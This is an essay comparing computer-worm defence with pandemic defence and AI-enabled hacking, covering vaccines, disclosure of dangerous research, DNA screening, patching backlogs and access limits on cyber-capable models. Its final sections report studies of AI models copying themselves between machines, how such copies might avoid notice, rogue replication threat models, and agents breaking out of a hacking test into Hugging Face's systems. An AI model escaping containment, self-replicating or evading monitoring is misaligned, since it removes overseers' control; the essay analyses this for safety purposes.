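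In 1976, the United States vaccinated about 45 million people in around ten weeks against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccine seems to have caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it, and the government stopped the programme. Even a large trial would probably miss a risk that small. In Moderna's trial, 15,000 people received the vaccine, so the chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that rare was about 14 percent. Among a billion people, it would cause 10,000 cases. Skipping the trials would also let through much more common side effects, and vaccines that don't work.

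Kurzweil (2020), in *AI-powered bio-tech can help deploy a vaccine in record time*, proposed to get round this with simulation. He expected computers to be able to model all of biology by the end of the decade and test treatments on simulated patients, "without the need for human trials", so that a cure could arrive in weeks. The decade is not over, but regulators have not moved far in that direction. In 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace some animal tests with computer models and laboratory-grown tissue, but it still requires tests on people for new vaccines.

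Testing updates to existing vaccines has become almost as quick as Kurzweil hoped. Manufacturers change the strains in the flu vaccine every year without a new large trial, because the rest of the vaccine stays the same and doctors have long experience with it. The FDA treated COVID-19 boosters similarly in 2022. It asked manufacturers at the end of June to target the latest Omicron variants and authorised the new boosters about nine weeks later, on 31 August. It relied on animal data for the exact formula and human data for a closely related one. These updates are medicine's equivalent of antivirus signature updates. They are possible only when somebody has already tested the basic vaccine, which nobody will have done for an unfamiliar kind of pathogen.

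### Making doses and persuading people

Money can shorten the manufacturing step. According to IEEE Spectrum, the US government agreed in July 2020 to pay nearly $2 billion for 100 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine if it succeeded. Governments and companies built up production during the trials, accepting that they might have to throw the doses away. Even so, by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, because richer countries had bought most of the early supply. Software users don't have to wait for supply in this way, because everyone can download a patch at once.

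People also have to agree to the vaccine. In October 2021, when free doses were plentiful in the United States, a survey by the health research organisation KFF found that more than a quarter of adults had not had one. Code Red's victims were slow to patch too, but Microsoft eventually solved most of that problem by installing updates automatically. No democratic government could do the same with a vaccine. Government support for vaccines can also weaken after a pandemic. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects on mRNA vaccines like Moderna's and Pfizer's, even though these are the fastest type to design.

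The vaccines still prevented an estimated 14 million to 20 million deaths in their first year of use, according to one widely cited model by Watson and colleagues in 2022. But COVID-19 had killed millions of people before the first doses arrived, so this defence did not keep the pathogen "at a nuisance level".

### How people differ from computers

Nobody can redesign or reinstall a human body or a forest. Isolating people is also harder than disconnecting computers. A company can take its servers offline for a day, but people who stay at home for months lose income and schooling, and others must still go out to supply everyone with food, power and medical care.

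Other differences favour the defence. A computer without the right signature or patch stays vulnerable however often a worm attacks it, but the human immune system can learn to fight pathogens that are new to it. Most people who survive an infection have some protection against reinfection. People also vary genetically far more than copies of Windows do, so a single pathogen is unlikely to affect everyone in the same way. But immunity takes days to develop, and a new pathogen can kill many people in that time.

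Physical barriers may be the best advantage. A good respirator filters particles out of the air whatever virus they carry, so it works on the first day of an outbreak and against pathogens that nobody has identified. Ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light also work without anyone having to identify the pathogen. The nearest equivalent in computing is the default firewall, but a firewall is a program with flaws that an attacker can exploit. No change to a virus's genes will get it through a filter that stops the particles it travels in. In *BioShield*, a plan by advisers to the Lifeboat Foundation, Maurer recommends that governments stockpile two reusable respirators for every citizen, and estimates that one of them can replace hundreds of disposable ones.

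A malware writer can test a program in private as often as necessary, but someone who engineers a pathogen can't find out how it spreads among people without releasing it, and can't correct it afterwards. This difficulty probably deters or defeats many attempts, but it doesn't limit the damage if one succeeds.

So the most likely biological counterpart of what worked against worms is a combination of barriers that already exist when the outbreak starts and a vaccine that arrives before people tire of them, rather than the rapid response Kurzweil emphasised.

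### Kurzweil and Joy against the 1918 genome

In October 2005, American scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed some 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. They also published its full genome in GenBank, a public database. In the New York Times article *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the publication "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They repeated Joy's point that a bomb requires rare materials as well as a design, and added that a contagious virus could kill far more people. They argued that scientists should publish what they learned from the genome but share the full sequence only with researchers who gave suitable security assurances. They also asked for international agreements to limit such publications and for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences.

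Kurzweil had gone further on his own eight days earlier. In KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005), he called on the government to take the genome offline at once. Scientists who needed the genome would have to pass a security investigation and sign a secrecy agreement enforced by criminal penalties. He also wanted Congress to ban government websites from publishing similar data.

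This is hard to reconcile with his 2003 claim that open knowledge made the software defence possible. He did credit the success to knowledge being available to "responsible practitioners", and his 2005 proposal would still have given such people the genome. But nobody vetted the people who defended computers. Anyone could read about a flaw on Bugtraq, and some of the best defenders were amateurs or students. Security checks and secrecy agreements would have excluded many of them.

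The article does fit what Kurzweil wrote in 2000, because giving up one dangerous kind of publication while the research continues is fine-grained relinquishment. Joy's position had also changed. In 2000 he wanted to limit the pursuit of certain knowledge, but the joint article objects only to scientists' publishing the virus's genome, not to their reconstructing the virus, and it asks for a large investment in defence. In this case, the two men nearly agreed on how broad relinquishment should be. Kurzweil still relied on the precedent, though, and six weeks later he told the Council on Foreign Relations that people could take some comfort from the response to software viruses.

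Joy was still making this case in a 2006 interview, where he argued for limiting access to dangerous information, a much narrower proposal than stopping the research that produces it. He was also investing in defence. In February of that year, Kleiner Perkins, the venture capital firm where he was a partner, announced a $200 million fund for pandemic and biological defence.

A US government advisory board reviewed the work beforehand and supported publication. Later experiments showed that the 2009 swine flu vaccine protected mice against the 1918 virus. There has been no known attack with the virus in the two decades since, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because such attacks are rarely attempted.

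Kurzweil and Joy ended with a broader rule, that people should treat the genetic sequences of disease-causing viruses with as much care as nuclear weapon designs. Applied literally, this rule would have been disastrous in January 2020. The Chinese scientist Zhang Yongzhen and his colleagues had the COVID-19 genome by 5 January and published it on 11 January without their government's permission. Moderna began designing its vaccine straight away. A sensible rule has to distinguish between a virus that is already spreading, where defenders everywhere need the sequence and secrecy protects nobody, and one that exists only in a laboratory or a database.

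### Disclosure when there is no patch

Coordinated disclosure works in software because the manufacturer can fix a flaw before the details are published. If somebody discovers how to make a pathogen more dangerous, there is often no manufacturer to notify. No company can change the human body within a 90-day disclosure window, and a vaccine might take years or never arrive, in which case delaying publication only postpones the danger.

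In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) argue that biological security rules mostly control materials, such as samples of dangerous germs, and work poorly for information. An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm. The paper's first recommendation is to consider the hazard before starting the work, since it is much easier not to produce a dangerous result than to contain one. It also recommends that researchers ask how much a result would help well-meaning and malicious people, and release it in whatever way gives malicious people the least advantage. This approach is more demanding for researchers than software disclosure, because there may be results that nobody should publish in full, or even seek.

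One of their cases also shows a drawback of secrecy. In 2013, Californian public health scientists reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. Government laboratories later found that a standard antitoxin did work, and the sequence became public. Withholding the sequence until there was a treatment followed the same reasoning as a software embargo, but it also made the claim harder for other scientists to check. With the sequence, they might have discovered the mistake sooner.

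Secrecy is also harder to keep when several groups make the same discovery. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this problem *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If ten laboratories have the same dangerous result and each is 90 percent likely to keep it private, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A leaked software flaw does most of its harm before people install the patch, but a leaked biological result may remain useful to an attacker indefinitely.

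Smith and Sandbrink extended the argument in *Biosecurity in an Age of Open Science* (2022). Scientists increasingly share their data, computer code and early drafts openly, which makes research easier to check but also to misuse. They suggest keeping the most sensitive data in repositories that screen access requests, and having researchers describe their plans in advance so that others can spot the risks. This resembles the controlled access that Kurzweil and Joy wanted for the 1918 genome, but it would not keep every virus's sequence secret.

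### Screening orders for DNA

The companies that make DNA to order are biology's partial equivalent of an app store. Most of them compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Maurer called for every such company to screen, and warned that lists of whole organisms cause many false alarms, which staff have to examine by hand. Antivirus companies faced the same trade-off in the 1990s.

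Because screening is done by software, software methods work well on it. Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, reported in Science in 2025 that AI design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that screening programs missed. Before publishing, they told the companies and governments concerned and helped improve the programs. The improved programs caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The team left the most sensitive data with an independent organisation that decides who may see it. Coordinated disclosure worked in this biological case because the flaw was in a program that people could patch.

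The law is less advanced. The United States issued rules in 2024 that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025. The weakness of voluntary screening is that a company can save money and fill orders faster by skipping it. Regulation would strengthen the defence by stopping careful companies from losing business to careless ones, and it would not slow down vaccine trials.

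## Do AI tools now favour the attacker or the defender in software?

The team that found the gap in DNA screening could help repair it before publishing, because only a few companies had to install the improved programs. Most software has far more flaws and users. AI models now find flaws faster than people repair them, and attackers can use similar models. On present evidence, the models help companies that control their own code and can update it quickly. They probably help attackers against everyone else until repairs catch up, although attack statistics do not yet show a clear effect.

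### More searching on both sides

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In one of its models, a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender does not is called a zero-day. The defender misses any given flaw with probability (N − D)/N, so the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N zero-days.

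Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, because the defender has probably found a different flaw. If each finds five, the figure rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, then helps the defender once the defender has found most of the flaws.

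The effort an attacker needs follows the same pattern. An attacker has to find only two flaws to expect one zero-day if the defender has found five of the ten, but all ten if the defender has found nine.

Garfinkel and Dafoe treated better search tools as equivalent to more effort by both sides, so in their model these tools favour attackers at first and defenders later. The attackers' advantage could be mild if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, since a flaw that both know about is not a zero-day. Defenders gain the advantage only if they can find the great majority of flaws, and find them faster than developers create new ones.

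### When discovery outruns patching

In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, an attacker can still use the flaw until somebody writes a patch and users install it.

In an invented example, a program has 1,000 flaws, and people can write and install at most 100 patches a month. The table shows how many flaws an attacker can use at the end of the first month.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable if defenders patch all they find | Usable if they patch at most 100 |
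|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 500 | 250 | 450 |
| 900 | 90 | 810 |
| 950 | 47.5 | 855 |

With unlimited patching, the attacker's position is best when each side has found half the flaws, but with the limit, it keeps improving as both sides find more. If each side finds 900 flaws in the first month and none after that, defenders need nine months to reduce the number attackers can use to 90, which is still more than the initial 47.5. If developers also add 100 new flaws a month, defenders make no progress.

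AI could also raise the limit. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques, such as searching for flaws, but that rewriting code to remove flaws is purely defensive. Converting old programs to memory-safe languages is also purely defensive, and it prevents most errors of the kind that Code Red and Slammer exploited. So a model that writes good patches shifts the balance towards defence more reliably than one that only finds flaws.

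### What the models can do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

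The other tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range requires 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished the same range in six of ten attempts the following month, and a second range, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the first range could be chance, but the longer trend is clearer. In November 2025 the Institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had revised the estimate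 to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

These ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company network because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The tests measured only attack, so they don't show how much the model would help a defender.

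### Anthropic's programme for defenders

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. On 7 April 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could look for flaws in their own software (Anthropic, 2026). In June, it added about 150 more organisations to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

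Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) reports that the project's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Mozilla could do this because it writes Firefox, decides what to fix and sends updates directly to users.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone may use, had more trouble. Volunteers maintain many of them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and hired outside firms to check the results. By May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

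The backlog has grown since. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities on 22 May, of which maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. In those 164 days, it reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Outside firms had reviewed only about 6,400 of the nearly 38,000 total candidate flaws.

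The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic may not know about every patch, many reports are recent, and it sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check. Some will turn out to be false alarms or too minor to fix.

About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the public records and found them inconsistent, as he reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severely. Only one of Mythos's five reports to the widely used program cURL described a real vulnerability.

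Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This is a small sign that different searchers find the same flaws, which favours defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But duplicate reports take up maintainers' time. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, cURL stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after too many poor and AI-assisted reports, and the platform HackerOne paused new submissions to a similar scheme.

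Companies that repair their own code are much faster. Anthropic says that customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a tool for this. That is about 100 a day, some 30 times the rate for the open-source flaws. The comparison is loose, because the customers chose which flaws to fix and did not have to coordinate with anyone. But it suggests that the way people organise the work limits patching more than the models' abilities do.

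### How fast do people patch?

Once a patch exists, organisations still have to install it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the best recent data, which come from Verizon's yearly breach report. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days. The 13,000 organisations in the data had completely fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of those attackers are known to have used, down from 38 percent a year earlier.

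The data end in October 2025, so the surge in AI discovery of vulnerabilities did not cause the decline. Verizon's explanation, quoted by CyberScoop, is that there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them".

According to CISO Platform, the median organisation had 16 of the listed flaws to fix, compared with 11 the year before. Multiplying each number by the share of flaws that organisations fixed that year gives about 4.2 fixed flaws in both years. The calculation is rough because the shares do not describe the median organisation, but the result fits what we would expect if organisations had a fixed capacity for patching, as in the worked example. CISO Platform also reports that even in well-run organisations, 60 to 70 percent of the listed flaws remain open after a week.

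### How fast do attackers strike?

Google's analysts measure how long it takes attackers to exploit a flaw after a patch becomes available. The average was 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative average means that attackers typically exploited the flaw before the patch was available. However, the average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few that they used secretly for months before a patch was available can lower it considerably.

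VulnCheck's data look less alarming. Of the exploited flaws covered in its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), attackers had exploited 23 percent on or before the day of publication, down from 29 percent in 2025. For the other 77 percent, the first evidence of an attack came later, so quick patching could still have helped. But the median time between publication and the first known exploitation was falling.

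Attackers exploited 495 flaws for the first time in the first half of 2026. The security company VulnCheck calculates that this was 1.4 percent of the flaws published then, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. The fall means only that the number of published flaws grew faster than the number exploited. Rapid7, another security company, reports that the number of newly exploited flaws rose by up to 40 percent in the second quarter, while disclosures of serious flaws doubled. Both companies sell products that help customers decide what to patch.

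Attackers had used only 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers credited to AI tools, or 1.3 percent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* notes that this is about the same as the rate for all flaws. The low rate is reassuring about the flaws that defenders find and publish, but it is weak evidence about attackers' own use of AI, because criminals do not report the flaws they find with it.

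Investigators have seen attackers use AI, mostly to work faster. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the security firm's investigations in 2025, describes attackers using AI to research targets, write deceptive messages and develop malware. But Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, and traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. Those investigations predate Mythos Preview, so they don't show what has happened since.

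### The worms in the npm registry

The most notable new worms of this period spread through npm, a public registry run by GitHub from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code. The first, Shai-Hulud, appeared in September 2025. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for passwords and access tokens, which are codes that let software log in to a service. It posted what it found in a public GitHub repository. If it found a token for npm, it also added itself to the victim's own packages so that it could infect anyone who installed them.

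The first infected packages appeared on 14 September, and security researchers raised the alarm the next day. The worm reached more than 500 packages. GitHub removed them and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm, much as an antivirus program blocks files that match a known signature.

On 24 November, researchers found a second, larger outbreak in several hundred packages, and the final count was close to 800. At one stage about 1,000 new repositories of stolen data appeared every half hour, and the total passed 25,000. Some companies removed their infected packages within hours, but stolen tokens could remain useful long afterwards. Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency company, said the worm had probably exposed the credentials that thieves used to take about $8.5 million from its customers in December. The new version could also delete a victim's files if it failed to steal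 anything or spread.

Defenders stopped both outbreaks by deleting packages and cancelling stolen tokens, but the more lasting remedy was to change how people publish packages. After the first worm, GitHub announced that it would require stronger proof of identity and replace long-lived tokens with short-lived ones. It had not finished when the second worm arrived, and it cancelled the remaining old-style tokens in December. Microsoft had likewise changed the defaults in Windows after worms had shown the need.

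No public evidence establishes that either worm depended on AI. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks judged with moderate confidence that a language model had helped write one of the scripts in the September worm, partly because of the script's comments and emojis. That is plausible, but the worm spread by ordinary automation. AI use is better documented in a separate program that stole credentials. Mandiant found that it used an AI tool already installed on the victim's machine to look for GitHub and npm tokens.

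So these worms are evidence about software defence in general more than about AI. They show that self-replicating code can still spread faster than people react when a platform lets someone with one stolen token publish to thousands of users. They also show that it helps to have an administrator who can remove every infected package from the registry and change the rules for everyone.

### Who gets the strongest models

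Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in May on the grounds that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It hoped to release models of this class to the public once it had such safeguards. In the meantime, it let verified security professionals use its other models without some of the usual restrictions.

The US government also issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a notice on Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). 9to5Mac reported the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so the directive did not end that line of models.

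OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra differently. Its 2025 safety framework reserves the Critical level in cybersecurity for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and that the company had paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later.

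The public version of Astra refuses advanced requests about hacking. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to give the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. OpenAI also plans to widen access and relax some of these safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

Anthropic at first withheld an entire model, while OpenAI released its model and withheld one use of it. OpenAI's approach gives the public more of the benefit, but it depends on the model refusing that use even when people try to get round the restriction. This is difficult in cybersecurity because a defender testing a network and a criminal attacking one may make much the same request.

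### Relinquishment or a head start?

These limits fit the definition of fine-grained relinquishment fairly well. Two companies restricted access to a dangerous capability that they could have sold to everyone, while the rest of the field carried on. Like Apple's restrictions on apps, the limits also take an option away from lawful users. Kurzweil praised the software industry for not certifying its practitioners, but leading AI companies now check who practitioners are before giving them access to the strongest tools.

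On the other reading, nobody relinquished anything, because the companies built the models and about 200 organisations are using Mythos Preview for what it does best. Anthropic presents the arrangement as a temporary advantage for defenders. In this respect it resembles coordinated disclosure.

The readings differ mainly over what happens when the delay ends. The limits were a head start for defenders if anyone can eventually use the full capabilities, but companies will have permanently given up a practice if they keep refusing attack requests from people they have not verified. Anthropic's plan contains both, since the company wants to release the models widely but with lasting safeguards against misuse.

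Kurzweil's objection to restricting knowledge applies on either reading, because the restriction also denies most defenders access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. For now, it answers that publicly available models can already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

### If anyone can download an equivalent

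The limits become much less effective once a comparable open model exists. Anyone can download it, run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and no company can recall the copies. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other developers would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) explains that publishing software often helps defenders more than attackers, but the benefit is smaller where solutions are hard to spread. It tentatively predicts that open release will favour attackers more as AI models become more capable. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that a lead may stop mattering when a field approaches a ceiling on performance. If the defenders' model can find nearly every flaw and the attackers' model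 catches up, the defenders cannot get ahead again by buying a better one.

The best reply is that a patched flaw stays patched. In the earlier example, suppose defenders alone have the new tool for six months, find 900 of the 1,000 flaws and patch 100 a month. When attackers get an equally good tool and also find 900, they can use only the 360 that are still unpatched. If the defenders' head start is nine months, that number falls to 90. Temporary limits can therefore be worthwhile, but only to the extent that people patch flaws while the limits last.

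A head start of six to twelve months may be plenty for Mozilla. But at their recent pace of about three patches a day, open-source maintainers would in that time fix roughly 600 to 1,200 of the more than 4,000 flaws Anthropic has reported that still need fixing. A head start also doesn't protect old routers or hospital devices that no longer receive updates. These can stay connected for years, as machines infected with Conficker did, and an attacker with a capable open model would find the same flaws in them.

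## Does the precedent apply to AI systems that could copy themselves?

Kurzweil did not expect the software immune system to protect people from every kind of AI. In his 2006 talk, he argued that nanobots could protect people from engineered germs, and intelligent technology could protect them from nanobots, because a defence has to be more intelligent than whatever it fights. He had no such defence against strong AI, by which he meant human-level AI that can improve its own design. If a system is more intelligent than you and bent on your destruction, he said, "there is really not much you can do about it". He wrote the same year that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable in this area". His best suggestion was to keep society open and democratic so that the AI growing out of it would share those values, though he admitted that this was not foolproof.

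In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a TIME essay, Kurzweil (2024) still relied mainly on values and institutions. He wanted AI safety research, better government, and a world in which many people share the powers of AI. He thought it very difficult to usefully restrict any fundamental AI capability. The essay does not mention computer viruses, so it does not apply their precedent to AI, the technology he had called the most daunting. Its reassuring example is that the world has avoided the nuclear war that most people around him thought almost inevitable when he was growing up. That is a precedent for restraint, closer to the kind Joy chose. One essay can't show that Kurzweil has given up the virus precedent, and he still expected AI to strengthen defences against the threats it creates.

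By Kurzweil's own account, the analogy with computer viruses does not hold for superintelligence, meaning AI that can outthink the people defending against it, which no worm has ever done. Weaker AI systems are more comparable to worms because people can still study them and exploit their mistakes. Researchers have begun to test whether these systems can copy themselves.

### A worm of 54 gigabytes

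An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. To copy itself, a model has to move its weights to another machine, along with the software that lets it take actions, and start both there.

Slammer was 404 bytes long. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, has 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is about 130 million times the size of Slammer. A 100-megabit-per-second connection could send Slammer in about 30 microseconds but would need 72 minutes to send the model.

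The copy also needs somewhere to run. Slammer could use any machine with the vulnerable database software, but a model like Qwen3.6-27B normally needs an expensive graphics processor, and the most capable models need many such chips working together. Most of these chips are in data centres, whose owners have good reason to notice if someone uses them without paying. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs too many resources.

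Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, thinks the traffic alone would expose most models. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new host would be conspicuous. This is true if somebody monitors the network. A transfer of 54 gigabytes would stand out less in a home, where it is equivalent to roughly eight hours of ultra-high-definition video, or at companies that work with AI, which routinely move files of that size.

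Large files and scarce chips lower a self-copying model's birth rate, and conspicuous traffic raises its death rate, which makes it less likely to pass the epidemic threshold. If defenders usually find each copy before it has made another working copy, the model dies out.

### What a worm could not do

Slammer carried a single exploit, so one patch or one filter was enough to stop it. A model could look for a different flaw on each machine. In the growth formula for worms, N would then be the number of machines with suitable hardware and at least one flaw the model can find. A patch for one flaw might hardly reduce N.

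Signatures would also work poorly against an openly published model. A scanner could easily recognise unaltered copies, because their weights are identical, but it would flag the many copies running lawfully on other machines too. Defenders would have to judge what the model was doing, as heuristic detection does with programs.

Unlike a worm, a model might also be able to rent the machines it runs on, using money it had earned or stolen. The company renting them out would then have no flaw to patch.

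METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, studied this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024. It found no decisive barrier to large numbers of sufficiently capable AI agents supporting themselves outside anyone's control. It estimated that agents that captured 5 percent of the market in one kind of e-mail fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If a high-end chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $300 million would rent nearly 14,000 of them for a year. The models of 2024 were well short of the capability this would require. The estimate also depends on agents competing successfully with experienced criminals and getting past the identity checks of banks and cloud companies.

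### Testing the separate skills

The UK AI Security Institute uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. The first published version, in April 2025, had 65 tasks in 20 groups, covering four areas: obtaining a model's weights, getting the model to run on new machines, obtaining money and other resources, and staying in operation. In 15 of the groups, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models still struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

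Success rates on the Institute's replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the skills were improving only in controlled, simplified environments. The Institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. It also had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

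A score of 60 percent on separate tasks also overstates the chance of completing the whole sequence. A model with a 60 percent chance at each of four tasks in a row would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. It could try again, but on a monitored network each failed attempt might alert someone.

### Whole copies in 2026

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a Californian group that studies the risk of losing control of AI, reported that AI models had broken into machines, transferred a model's files and started a working copy, all without human help. Each copy could then attack another machine. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in up to 33 percent of attempts, and a larger Qwen model in 6 to 19 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81 percent, but it was copying Qwen, because Anthropic does not publish the weights of its models. Its score therefore measures skill at breaking in and installing a model,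 rather than at copying itself.

Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* reports that Qwen3.6-27B spread across four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it after three stages, an average of about 54 minutes per stage. If every copy made another at that pace, the number of copies would double every 54 minutes, not much slower than Code Red's 37 minutes. If two-thirds of the attempts failed and took just as long, doubling would take a little over two hours.

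So a small model's size does not necessarily make it slow. But Code Red had more than 359,000 vulnerable machines available, whereas Palisade planted the flaws in its test machines and made sure they could run the model. O'Reilly thought the results might look much less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring.

*Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) describes a second experiment, a prototype virus from the University of Toronto and three other institutions. The virus runs an AI model on the machines it infects and uses the model to work out how to infect more. Its author does not need to pay for computing power, but the virus can run only on machines with suitable processors.

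In October Anthropic tested much cheaper hardware. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises three results. A model with 9 billion weights worked out how to run an AI model on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also ran a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, directed copying across a simulated network of Android devices and reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

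At 0.39 tokens per second, the 15 TV boxes would need about 15 days to plan and carry out one break-in if it took 500,000 tokens. According to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic expected such systems to replicate slowly and was more concerned that nobody could switch them off from a central point. Conficker still had nearly a million infected machines after six years, which shows that a replicator can persist for a long time when owners don't notice it.

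Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He has a good case about the copying test, because the simulated devices had an opening that required no login and were too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

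Anthropic acknowledged both limits. It expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, but called this a rough estimate. Kurtzer's objection is weaker against Palisade's study, in which the copies ran on the machines they had taken over. But neither study tested a self-hosted model against active defenders on machines with only naturally occurring flaws.

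### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking an internal test of hacking skills, with some safeguards off and no direct internet access. They got out through previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service that supplied software packages.

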